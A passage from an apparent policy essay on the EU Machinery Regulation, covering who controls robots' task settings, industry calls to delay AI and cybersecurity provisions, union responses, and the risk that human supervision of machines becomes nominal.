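The maker has more say over a robot's jobs than the word "supervision" suggests, because it defines the task and movement space and so decides what a site manager or caregiver can ask for. Within that space, the laws don't specify whether the caregiver, the resident or a scheduling program decides who gets up at eight. The Machinery Regulation has no rule about whether a person being lifted wants to get up, although it is detailed enough to require, as a general rule, that a fabric sling for lifting people can hold fourteen times its maximum load.

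Some of this restraint is sensible, since a law about machines is poorly suited to deciding who goes first in a nursing home. But the weight a robot assigns to a truck crossing or a patient's objection is a setting inside the machine, and the regulation restricts changes to that setting only where they could cause danger. At little cost, the regulation could at least require makers to state in the instructions who can change a robot's jobs and priorities, and to have the robot record who changed them.

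### Too much law, or too little oversight

Makers have objected mainly to cost and uncertainty. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations warned that people might interpret and apply the Machinery Regulation's new requirements differently. They wanted to postpone independent checks of AI safety systems until at least 24 months after the Commission finished its guidance on them, according to ETUC, the European trade union confederation, which opposed the delay.

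CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for more time to prepare for rules that protect machines' software from tampering. It said the relevant standards weren't due until late 2026 and that small firms would bear a disproportionate burden. According to IBF Solutions' summary, the unions replied that companies that had been unwilling to prepare so far wouldn't do so with more time either.

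The makers have the better argument about AI, because a company can't plan for an outside check if it doesn't know whether its software counts as "self-evolving". The unions are more convincing on tampering, because remote access is an old and well-known danger. As of late July 2026, the amendments had not changed the regulation's start date of 20 January 2027, but makers had become exempt from most of the AI Act.

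The opposite objection is that these requirements may produce oversight in name only. An inspector can confirm that a supervisor has a screen, a stop button and a training certificate, but not that she is still exercising judgement late in a night shift.

The objection is strongest for machinery. The Machinery Regulation requires a working supervisory function but not an attentive supervisor, and the one duty the 2026 amendment didn't carry over is the duty to give supervisors competence, authority and support. Employers could still test whether their oversight works. Airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images their screeners check, and a contractor could likewise stage a few harmless faults each month and count how many the supervisor catches.
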